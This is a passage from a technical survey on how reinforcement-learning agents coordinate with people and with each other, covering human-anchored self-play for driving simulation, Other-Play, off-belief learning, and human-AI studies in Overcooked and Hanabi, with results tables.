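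The KL penalty produced nearly all of the gain. In a separate comparison, agents with only the task reward scored 0.70, adding the log τ(a) reward gave 0.69, and adding the KL penalty instead gave 0.73. A policy maximizes the log τ(a) reward by always taking the anchor's most probable action, but minimizes the KL penalty by varying its actions as the anchor does. Human drivers act differently from one another in the same situation, so a policy that always picks the most common action is unrealistic.

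A high realism score doesn't establish that agents follow human conventions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues calculated that a policy which never moves would score 0.50 under the 2023 version of the measure, compared with 0.62 for GIGAFLOW and 0.72 for the recorded drivers. Chang and colleagues show a scene in which the recorded car turned into a car park and the simulated one drove straight on. Either choice was acceptable, but the score fell because the simulated car didn't match the recording. When sensor errors make recorded cars appear to collide, agents score higher if they reproduce the collision.

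Cornelisse and colleagues point out another difficulty with the main experiments of Chang and colleagues. Pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths during training, so the agents were exposed to human behaviour through them as well as through the anchor.

### How much human data the anchor needs

Cornelisse and colleagues removed this second source of human behaviour and varied the amount of data behind the anchor. They trained each policy in two stages:

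1. They cloned between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving, using only the path of the Waymo vehicle in each scene because the sensors recorded it most accurately. The clone then stayed fixed as the anchor.
2. They trained a new policy from scratch by self-play for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving. It earned 1 for reaching its goal and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road, and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.075 pulled it towards the anchor.

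The policy controlled every road user during training, which took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card. For comparison, the researchers tested SMART, an imitation model trained on the full dataset of 52 days of driving. All results in the table come from 10,000 scenes held out of training. Success means reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human data | Collisions with copies | Collisions in replay | At-fault in replay | Off-road in replay | Success in replay |
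|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days (imitation) | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to well below the imitation model's rate. The anchor succeeded only 37% of the time in replay, yet the policy trained with it succeeded 97% of the time. More data improved the anchor considerably but made little further difference to at-fault collisions.

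Other results are less favourable. Thirty minutes of data barely changed the success rate, because agents drove off the road more often. Their off-road rates of 1.1% to 1.4% are close to the 1.2% that Cornelisse and colleagues measured when they converted recorded human paths into the simulator's actions. The anchored agents may therefore be reproducing small errors in the data, which unanchored agents were not trained to imitate.

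With an anchor trained on 10 minutes of human data, total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9% even though at-fault collisions fell. Collisions that weren't the agent's fault rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. With 30 minutes of data they were still at 1.3%, about twice the rate without an anchor. This is probably because anchored agents drive more slowly, so replayed cars, which cannot brake to avoid them, hit them from behind more often. Real drivers would avoid many of these collisions, but the benefit of human data still looks larger from the at-fault rate alone than from the total rate.

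The anchor also made collisions less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each at-fault collision would change the tested car's velocity, which is a good predictor of injury. Without human data, the change exceeded 15 mph in 23.3% of 213 collisions. With human data, it did so in 2.0% of 62, or about one collision. One collision is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but a drop from about 50 severe collisions to one is unlikely to be chance.

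### The strength of the penalty

Cornelisse and colleagues measure the divergence from the anchor in the opposite direction from piKL, the Diplomacy method. If π is the trained policy and τ is the anchor, they use D(τ ‖ π) instead of D(π ‖ τ). This penalty grows without limit as π's probability for any action that the anchor sometimes takes approaches zero, so the trained policy always keeps some probability on human actions.

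It still doesn't guarantee the human convention. Take the earlier road-side game in which the anchor keeps right 95% of the time and matching is worth 1. With this form of the penalty, both drivers keep left with probability p in equilibrium if

2p − 1 = λ(p − 0.05) / (p(1 − p)).

At λ = 0.1, there is a stable equilibrium where drivers keep left 87% of the time, compared with 99.9% under piKL's penalty. This equilibrium disappears when λ exceeds about 0.134, compared with 0.156 for piKL. These thresholds don't apply directly to the driving experiments, where agents incur the penalty at every step of a trip and the training algorithm rescales rewards.

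### The hardest scenes

Many Waymo scenes involve no interaction, so Cornelisse and colleagues selected the 200 scenes in which the Waymo vehicle's path crossed other paths most often. They ran each policy ten times in each scene. The at-fault rates below have standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

| Human data | At-fault in replay | At-fault with rule-based drivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
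| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 52 days (imitation) | 2.7% | Not tested |

The anchored agents' advantage over the imitation model in at-fault collisions nearly disappears here, though they still completed far more trips. Their advantage over unanchored self-play also shrinks when the other drivers can react. With 3 hours of data, it is only 0.2 points among rule-based drivers, well within the noise.

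The number of training scenes mattered more than human data. Increasing it from 10 to 50,000 reduced at-fault collisions in these hard replay scenes from 46.2% to 4.9% without an anchor to human data, and from 34.6% to 2.6% with 30 minutes of human data. Much of the apparent incompatibility with people in small experiments was therefore a lack of general driving skill.

### Why the imitation model collides with its own copies

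The imitation model collided more often when driving with copies of itself than in replay, even though the copies had learned to drive like the people in the recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest this is because the model trained on far fewer steps than the self-play agents and never practised with partners that were learning too.

Errors also build up when every driver is a clone. In replay, one clone may drift off course, but the surrounding cars stay on recorded paths that fitted together. When clones drive all the cars, each one's errors put the others in situations that the recordings don't cover. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives a single-car example in which a cloned driver failed to slow down for a stopping vehicle ahead, because such moments are rare in the data. The same model trained through self-play slowed down and went round the vehicle.

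Poor coordination may be another cause. Chang and colleagues explain that SMART predicts each vehicle's next action separately, based on everything that has happened so far. Two copies that arrive at a junction together can therefore both go, like the separately cloned drivers discussed earlier. They can react a moment later, but near-misses are also rare in the recordings, so the model has few examples of how to recover.

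The results with less data fit this explanation. With 10 minutes of data, the imitation model collided in 11.9% of cases when driving among copies of itself and in 32.0% in replay. With 52 days of data, collisions were more common among copies than in replay. The extra data cut the replay collision rate by a factor of seven but only halved the rate among copies. More recordings teach a model to handle its own car, but they don't help two copies choose different actions at the same moment.

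However, the rates of 6.1% and 4.4% are not strictly comparable, because the first averages over all the vehicles the model controlled and the second covers only the Waymo vehicle. The model also left the road in 53.5% of cases in the first test and 1.1% in the second, which is hard to explain by a change of partners alone. In the 2024 study, where the replay test used a randomly chosen vehicle, the clone collided about equally often in both tests. The gap between 6.1% and 4.4% is therefore, on its own, weak evidence about coordination.

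### A different convention or a different speed

Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that a little human data steers agents away from "effective-but-alien equilibria". A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), also says self-play should be combined with human data to avoid non-human equilibria. But the biggest measured difference between agents anchored to human data and unanchored agents is how fast they drive.

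In scenes where the recordings last up to nine seconds, unanchored agents finished their trips in 3.8 seconds on average and anchored agents in 6.4 seconds. The unanchored agents were on average 13.3 m ahead of or behind the human driver along the route, but only 2.4 m to one side. The anchor reduced these distances to 5.6 m and 1.3 m. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the sideways error mostly to agents swerving around replayed cars.

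The reward explains why the agents hurry. Its discount factor of 0.99 applies ten times a second, so a reward loses nearly 10% of its value for every second of delay. Reaching the goal is worth 0.68 after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4 seconds. If a crash carries a penalty of 1, happens halfway through the faster trip and ends it, an agent gains by hurrying as long as this adds less than about 10 percentage points to its risk of crashing. Few people would accept that much added risk to save less than three seconds.

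Driving at a human speed is therefore not a best response under this reward, even on an empty road. By the test in the first section, the difference in speed comes from a different reward. Other researchers have had the same problem. Chang and colleagues found that a reward for reaching goals made agents accelerate unnaturally, and that removing it from anchored agents made them more realistic. The GIGAFLOW agents discounted rewards by only about 0.3% per second, but their developers still kept red lights to 10 seconds or less so that discounting would not lead the agents to learn to run them.

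Speed doesn't explain all the differences that Cornelisse and colleagues report, since anchored agents also keep a greater distance, cut in less and yield more at junctions. But an impatient driver could follow the same convention as a patient one and still keep less distance, cut in more and yield less. The Tartu junctions described earlier give clearer evidence of a different convention, because the car with priority usually gave way. However, Sisask and colleagues had set the penalties for collisions and discomfort to their maximum values, which may have made that car unusually cautious.

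Two experiments would help separate the explanations. In one, researchers would train unanchored agents with a reward that doesn't favour early arrival. If those agents still drove safely with copies of themselves but collided with people, impatience could not be the cause. In the other, researchers would test cross-play by pairing agents from separate training runs. These agents should collide more with each other than with their own copies if the runs had settled on different arbitrary conventions, but about equally often if they had all learned to hurry in the same way.

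### What human replay can show

Replay penalises any change in timing, whatever its cause. Suppose the recorded driver waited for a van to pass and then pulled out. If an agent reaches the junction two seconds earlier, it meets the replayed van, which cannot brake, and the simulator counts a collision that a real van driver might easily have avoided. The agent may have learned that the van has priority and misestimated only its speed.

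Replay can also hide a mismatch. If a recorded driver stopped to let the Waymo vehicle out, the replayed car will stop for any agent, including one that would have pulled out anyway. A replayed driver also cannot respond to the agent by hesitating, sounding a horn or taking advantage of one that always gives way, so the test leaves out these parts of the human equilibrium.

An agent can also learn to do well in replay without learning to coordinate. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents among replayed drivers. In replay, these agents had an at-fault rate of 0.2% to 0.3%, lower than for any agent trained by self-play. The rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. They had learned to keep clear of cars that never react, which helps little when two drivers are each waiting for the other to move.

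Reactive partners avoid this problem only if they react as people do. Rule-based drivers make room for an aggressive car, so tests that use them may underestimate the harm it would cause among people. Chang and colleagues tested 38 driving planners with their anchored agents as the surrounding traffic. The results agreed less with those from replayed traffic than an imitation model's results did. The team interprets this as a sign that their agents react more realistically, but unrealistic reactions would also have reduced the agreement.

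The replay results show that a little human data makes self-play agents fit better into recorded traffic, but they don't show that the agents have adopted the human rule for who goes first.

### Cities with other conventions

An anchor reflects the driving conventions of the place where its data was collected. Wang and colleagues tested a mismatch by running a policy cloned from Boston drivers, who drive on the right, in Singapore, where people drive on the left. Without further training, the policy reached its goal 42% of the time.

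They then continued training the clone by self-play in a simulation of Singapore, with a KL penalty for diverging from the original Boston clone. The simulation used the city's map, speed limits and traffic density, but no recordings of its drivers. The success rate rose to over 90%, and the realism score, which compares the agents with recorded Singapore drivers, rose from 0.679 to about 0.765.

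The agents could learn to keep left because the map included the direction of traffic. The simulator placed cars and their goals on the lane network, so every trip began on the local side of the road. Most of what the anchor had learned, such as how to steer along a lane or brake behind another car, was useful in both cities. The penalty discouraged switching sides, but evidently not strongly enough to prevent it.

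The method is limited because a map doesn't show how small a gap local drivers will pull into or who gives way when the signs leave it unclear. For these conventions, the agents have only the Boston anchor and whatever self-play happens to select. The success rate measures whether agents reach their goals in simulation, with no Singapore drivers reacting to them, so it doesn't test whether they follow these conventions.

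The result bears on an objection in *TerraZero* (2026), which describes another method of self-play without demonstrations. The paper argues that penalties for departing from human data stop agents from exploring beyond the recorded behaviour. In Singapore, the penalty still allowed agents to adopt the opposite side of the road.

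## Zero-shot coordination: avoiding arbitrary conventions without human data

A developer without recordings of people can try to train agents that don't need arbitrary conventions. This is the aim of research on zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with an independently trained partner at first meeting, without having agreed on a convention. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of several companies building self-driving cars that will meet in unfamiliar traffic. The companies can agree on a learning rule beforehand, but each trains its own cars and can't coordinate the resulting policies, so they need a rule that will produce compatible policies when they all use it.

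An agent joining a group that already has a convention has to match it, however arbitrary, so Lerer and Peysakhovich gave their agents recordings of the group's behavior. In zero-shot coordination, by contrast, an agent has no data about its partner but can assume that the partner's designer was solving the same problem. That assumption doesn't hold for people who learned their habits from other people.

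### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues explain their method with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. Both earn 1 if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. If nothing distinguishes the levers, the strangers can only pick at random, which earns 0.1 on average. Now suppose that one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1. Picking at random among the nine better levers earns 1/9, or about 0.11, while always pulling the worse one earns 0.9. Mixing the two doesn't help. If both players pull the worse lever with probability q, and otherwise pick at random among the other nine, they earn

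0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9,

which is highest at q = 1. Self-play that maximises the pair's score would never settle there, because two copies can always agree on a lever that pays 1.

The method, called Other-Play, leads agents to the 0.9 lever by making labels useless. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of its states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected reward of the two policies together. Other-Play maximises the average of

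J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all symmetries φ. In practice, the simulator relabels the game at random for each agent in every episode. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" then matches its copy only one time in nine, because the copy's lever 3 is usually a different lever. Only the 0.9 lever stays in place under every relabelling.

Relabelling both policies in the same way never changes their reward, so relabelling one partner at random gives the same expected reward as relabelling both independently at random. Other-Play therefore scores a policy as if two designers had each labelled the game at random.

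In the road-side game, left and right are symmetric and there is no third option, so every policy scores one half under Other-Play, the same as choosing a side at random. If each driver could also stop and let the other pass, earning 0.8 whatever the other did, Other-Play would train both to stop.

### Hanabi

Most of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players who can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to play each colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point for every card it plays successfully, up to 25. With two players, each holds five cards. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

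- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the partner's cards that match it. This uses up one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- **Discard a card.** The team gets one hint token back.
- **Play a card.** If the card is the next one in its colour, it scores. If not, the team loses one of its three lives. Successfully playing a 5 also returns a hint token.

The game ends when the team runs out of cards or lives. Losing all three lives normally reduces the score to zero, though some researchers count the points already scored.

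Hints are scarce, so good teams use them to communicate more than their literal content. If two players agree to point out a colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play this". Agents trained by self-play invent many such codes. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

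The five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues applied Other-Play by shuffling them. They trained 12 agents with each method and paired agents from different runs. The average score was 2.5 with self-play and 15.3 with Other-Play. Among agents also trained to predict which of their cards were playable, Other-Play raised the average from 17.7 to 22.1. All of these agents scored about 24 when paired with copies of themselves.

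Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points scored before the pair lost its last life. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 deals and worse on three. The sample is small, but the difference is more than five times the standard error of either average.

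The self-play agent in this test had coordinated well with agents from other runs that differed only in their random seed, scoring 20.99, but it coordinated badly with people. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) therefore describes agreement between seeds as necessary but not sufficient for zero-shot coordination.

### Ties that remain

Random relabelling doesn't always leave a single best policy. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) formalises the designers' task as the label-free coordination problem. Each designer receives the game with random labels, trains policies for all the players and keeps one. The kept policies then play together.

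Other-Play can fail to avoid arbitrary conventions in a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. Each sees the other's first choice before the second round. In the first round they can only pick at random. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they pick at random again.

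Repeating and switching both earn 0.5 on average, the most that Other-Play can achieve here. The first round averages 0, and the second earns 1 in the half of games where the players matched in the first. When a player who repeats meets one who switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the average falls to −0.5. In the experiments, some independent runs of Other-Play learned to repeat and others learned to switch. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties between policies like this one may explain why Other-Play agents in Hanabi scored about 8 points less with agents from other runs than with copies of themselves.

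Treutlein and colleagues solve this by adding a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several policies, up to 32 in the experiments, and ranks them with a function that all the designers share. This function can even be a randomly initialised neural network with a fixed seed. They prove that this method is optimal for label-free coordination, but argue that the result shows the problem was badly posed. Agreeing on a random function in advance is the kind of arbitrary arrangement that zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. They would instead let designers share high-level ideas but not seeds, parameters or code, though they concede that the line between the two is vague.

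A preference for simple policies might count as a high-level idea, and it would favour repeating over switching. But it helps only if every designer finds the same policy simple or natural. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which language-model agents could coordinate through the meaning of the options or the structure of the game, and they chose inconsistently between the two. They also tended to defend their chosen convention as the only natural one.

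### Taking actions literally

Other-Play also can't remove codes that don't depend on labels. Shuffling the colours in Hanabi doesn't stop two agents from using a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and one of the Other-Play agents did this. Such codes develop because each agent learns to interpret its partner's actions while the partner learns to rely on that interpretation. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) breaks this feedback loop.

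In off-belief learning, an agent interprets all past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, but assumes that everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. At level 1, π₀ acts at random. A random player is equally likely to hint green whether or not the green card is playable, so the hint reveals only which cards are green. The agent can still plan to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on their literal content.

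In one small example game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Bob can decline to guess, for a reward of 0.5. Alice can signal with a light bulb without penalty, give up 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1. Self-play agents use the bulb, but "on" means cat in about half the runs and dog in the other half, so pairs from different runs earn either 10 or −10. In off-belief learning, Bob treats the bulb as if Alice had set it at random. He learns nothing from it, so he would decline to guess. Alice can expect 0.5 from using the bulb, 1 from ending the game and 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes the barrier in every run.

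In theory, off-belief learning produces the same policy in every training run. On the last turn of a game, π₀ determines the player's beliefs about the hidden cards, and therefore the expected reward Q(a) of each action a. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), where T is a small constant, so equally good actions get equal probabilities. This fixes the expected rewards on the turn before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the first.

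The argument holds only when players take turns. Hu and colleagues' counterexample for simultaneous moves has the same payoffs as the road-side game, where off-belief learning is identical to self-play and can settle on either side. They suggest having players move in sequence, with each player's choice hidden from the next. The second driver would then assume that the first had picked a side at random, so neither side would look better and both drivers would choose at random.

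Level 2 uses the level-1 policy as π₀. Level-1 players give helpful hints, so a level-2 player can infer that the cards its partner points out are probably useful. Each further level interprets actions using the policy one level below. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The clone in the last column learned from human games on an online board game site.

| Training method | With copies | Across runs | With the human clone |
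|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (older networks) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Off-belief agents at level 1 score almost 21 points without using any conventions. Higher levels add nearly three points, and their agents lose almost nothing when paired with agents from other training runs. With the human clone, they score about twice as much as Other-Play agents do, though at level 4 this is seven points less than they score with each other. The clone's mistakes probably explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because in three-player Hanabi the clone scored 17.46 with copies of itself and only 14.09 with the best off-belief agents.

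### Training with many conventions

A developer can prepare an agent for many conventions instead of trying to avoid them. Researchers usually test this approach in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and a common reward. The cooks fetch ingredients, fill pots and deliver soup, and must divide the work without getting in each other's way.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 agents by self-play with different random seeds and saved a copy of each at the start, middle and end of training. They then trained a new agent to play well with all 96 copies. The copies stayed fixed, so the new agent had to adapt to them. Different seeds can lead to different conventions, and the earlier copies stand in for less skilled partners.

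When the agent trained without unskilled partners, the number of soups delivered with a human proxy, a model trained on human play, fell from 10.6 to 4.7. What looks like a clash of conventions may therefore partly be an inability to cope with a partner's mistakes. In a study with 114 people, participants scored higher with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with the alternatives, and preferred it. One alternative had trained with a clone of human play, but that clone had learned from only half of a dataset of five games per kitchen.

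Different seeds may still lead to the same convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) searches for new conventions directly by training each new partner to score well with copies of itself and badly with the most compatible of the earlier partners. In a cooking game, this also rewards a partner that begins with a secret handshake, such as putting a plate in an odd place, and sabotages the game if the other cook doesn't respond correctly. To prevent this, some training episodes begin with a random mixture of actions from both kinds of pairing and then continue with the partner's own copy, so a failed handshake is no longer a reliable sign that sabotage will be rewarded.

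Sarkar and colleagues trained one agent on the resulting set of conventions and tested it with 25 people in a ring-shaped kitchen. People scored 3.68 on average with this agent, compared with 2.08 with a self-play agent and 3.25 with an expert human. The researchers estimated that 20 of the 25 people most often followed convention 1, the ordinary self-play convention. The self-play agent still did badly, which suggests that it failed mainly when people departed from that convention, rather than because they preferred another. However, the estimate comes from games with the agent trained on the set of conventions, which may have influenced what people did.

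Training can vary the kitchen as well as the partner. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained partners by self-play across many computer-generated kitchens, then trained an agent with those partners in similarly varied kitchens. The agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating its partner's moves. In a test with 73 people in two kitchens, it earned the highest average reward and the best ratings for adapting to its partner. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas most of its competitors, including Fictitious Co-Play and the method of Sarkar and colleagues, had trained in the kitchens where they were tested.

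In a simpler task where two agents had to meet at one of two goals, agents trained by self-play in varied environments handled new goal positions well but did worse with unfamiliar partners. When both the goal positions and the partner were new, they earned about half as much reward as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) vary the partners' behaviour by penalising them for coming near certain states. For example, a cook who has to avoid one corner finds another route, and the main agent, which has no such penalty, learns to adjust. The method gradually reduces how often it blocks states that the task depends on, such as the place where cooks pick up plates.

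Kang and colleagues tested this in a game where four agents must each reach a different one of four destinations, which allows 24 possible assignments. Agents trained by self-play scored 990 with their copies but 77 with agents from other training runs. Fictitious Co-Play scored 236 across runs, and state blocking scored 957. State blocking also earned the highest scores with 40 human participants in all five standard Overcooked kitchens. Neither Kang's group nor Zhang's tested the other's method, so their results don't show which works better with people.

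ConventionPlay, the method of Sriraman and colleagues described earlier, also includes partners that can adapt. When some conventions gave higher rewards than others, this raised rewards by 10–50% with adaptable partners and lowered them by up to 5% with fixed ones. The loss comes from the few moves the agent uses to check whether its partner will switch conventions. All partners in these tests were simulated.

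### Conventions that independent learners would not find

Suppose everyone in a town pulls the third lever, which pays 1, because their parents did. A self-play agent trained elsewhere has a one in nine chance of having learned the same lever. An Other-Play agent always pulls the lever that pays 0.9, which is the best choice with a partner trained the same way but earns nothing in this town. The agent could have learned which lever to pull from a single recording of a resident.

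Other-Play averages over labels, so it can't select keeping left over keeping right, no matter how many people keep left. Off-belief learning from a random starting policy adds only meanings that follow, level by level, from literal meanings. Both methods may fail to find a human convention that began as a historical accident. Sriraman and colleagues also object that people don't always choose the solution that symmetry singles out, because personal context and earlier interactions shape their conventions.

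Better learners still have this limit. Chirra and colleagues found that coding agents, which write policies as programs, coordinate across runs far better than Other-Play or Fictitious Co-Play on a harder version of Overcooked. Independent learners may also happen to agree with people, as the self-play convention in the ring-shaped kitchen suggests, but their training doesn't guarantee it.

Training with varied partners can make up for this if the agent learns to recognise and follow a new convention, or if the human convention resembles one in the training set. Training often cannot cover every convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich's language game had 6,840 simple codes, so 32 self-play partners could represent fewer than 0.5% of them. An agent for that game would have to learn its partner's code during play.

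The agent also needs enough time to learn its partner's convention, and its early mistakes must do little harm. Suppose it plays ten rounds of the lever game with one of the townspeople and sees their choice after each round. It guesses among the nine better levers in the first round and copies its partner afterwards, for an average total of 9.1 points out of 10. With only one round, it averages 0.11. If a mismatch loses 20 points instead of scoring zero, the average total over ten rounds falls to −8.7, even though the agent makes at most one mistake. In Overcooked, cooks who block each other lose only a moment and can try again, but two cars meeting head-on at speed may crash before either can adapt.

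## Play with people in Hanabi and Overcooked

Without human data, a developer can only guess which conventions people will bring to a game. Researchers have tested agents with people in Overcooked and Hanabi to measure how much performance drops when the guess is wrong. They have also tried to reduce that drop with recordings, cloned partners and written rules.

### A cloned partner in Overcooked

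Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded 12 to 17 games of people playing together in each of five Overcooked kitchens. They split each kitchen's recordings in half and trained a clone on each half. One clone served as a training partner and the other as a human proxy for testing.

Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the human proxy they struggled to earn as much as a plain clone. An agent trained to play well with the first clone earned much more. Carroll and colleagues trained this agent on reward alone, using the recordings only to build its partner. They chose this over observationally augmented self-play, which assumes that the group's behaviour is an equilibrium, because they wanted to allow for people's mistakes.

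Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with a clone earned more than the agents trained without human data, and in the other two it earned about as much as the best of them. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the tests with the proxy. The researchers suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the proxy couldn't do.

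Some of these habits look like conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents relied on both cooks going round in a particular direction for each part of the task, although either direction works if both cooks keep to it. The agents kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of two pots, and waited beside it for soup while the person filled the other. This may be a lack of experience rather than a convention, since the agents had stopped using the second pot during training and so had little practice with a partner who used it.

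A clone also acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with one might help only because it exposes the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this was probably not the whole explanation, because agents trained in a varied population failed in much the same way as self-play agents, as did a planner that made a new joint plan after every move. But Strouse and colleagues later trained their Fictitious Co-Play agent without human data, and it did better with people than an agent trained with a clone. Enough variety among artificial partners can therefore replace at least a small amount of human data in Overcooked.

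### Human data in Hanabi

Hanabi, in which players can't see their own cards, depends more heavily on conventions. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, trained a clone on about 240,000 two-player games from an online board game site. The clone scored 19.7 when playing with copies of itself. An agent called BR-BC, trained to play well with the clone, scored 23.2 with it. Hu and colleagues took this high score with a fairly weak partner as a sign that the agent was exploiting the clone's quirks.

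Their own method, piKL3, keeps the agent close to human play in three stages, using the approach that Jacob and colleagues developed for Diplomacy:

1. **Build better partners.** Players that search ahead while staying close to the clone generate 250,000 games. A network learns to imitate them at several strengths of the penalty, which gives partners of different skill levels.
2. **Train a response.** An agent learns to score well with these partners, with a small bonus for actions that the clone considers probable.
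3. **Search during play.** The agent looks ahead before each move to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions, but otherwise stays close to its trained policy.

In the first experiment, 56 people each played with a human expert, with BR-BC and with piKL3, in random order and without knowing which was which. They had no chance to agree on conventions beforehand. A team that lost all three lives scored zero.

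| People tested | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| All 56, including two newcomers | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

Both agents had a higher overall average than the human experts, but each margin is less than one and a half standard errors if we treat the averages as independent. The results for expert players are more informative about conventions. Two experts who had not agreed on conventions beforehand scored 23.1 together, probably because the advanced community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. Such experts scored only 9.1 with beginners. The agents, which had learned from a site with a wide range of players and few experts, did better than the human experts when paired with beginners but worse when paired with experts.

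In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with BR-BC, and got perfect scores in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with BR-BC. Neither difference was significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.097 and 0.058). Hu and colleagues didn't test the three stages separately, so it isn't clear which of them helped. The Diplomacy tournament results are similarly unclear, since Diplodocus did only slightly better with people than an agent trained against a clone.

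### Whether people like their partner

People may find an agent hard to work with even if they score well with it. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), people played with a rule-based bot and with an agent trained by reinforcement learning to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The scores were not significantly different, but people generally viewed the learned agent negatively. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that they found it unpredictable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well.

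Conventions may explain part of this. The learned agent was trained with Other-Play, whose agents can still invent their own codes. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes the rule-based bot, SmartBot, as using common human conventions. However, comparing two agents can't separate the effect of their conventions from the effects of their other differences. The 2025 study, which had 241 participants, also found that people can prefer some learned agents to rule-based ones.

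### A benchmark built on human proxies

Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses human proxies built from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, another site. Players there follow the H-group conventions, a published collection of strategies that they mix and adapt. The team released 1,858 of the two-player games and 1,221 of the three-player games for training. The proxies stay on a server, where each entrant can play 1,000 evaluation games with them.

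The table gives the average scores with the proxies. Except where marked, methods that use human data had only the released games.

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone (BR-BC) | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play with a human anchor | 12.76 | 14.03 |
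| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given written conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *Best response to a clone, all data* | *22.59* | *18.80* |
| *Human proxies with each other* | *22.76* | *20.86* |

DeepSeek-R1 is a general language model that chose each move from a description of the game, and its scores come from only 100 games.

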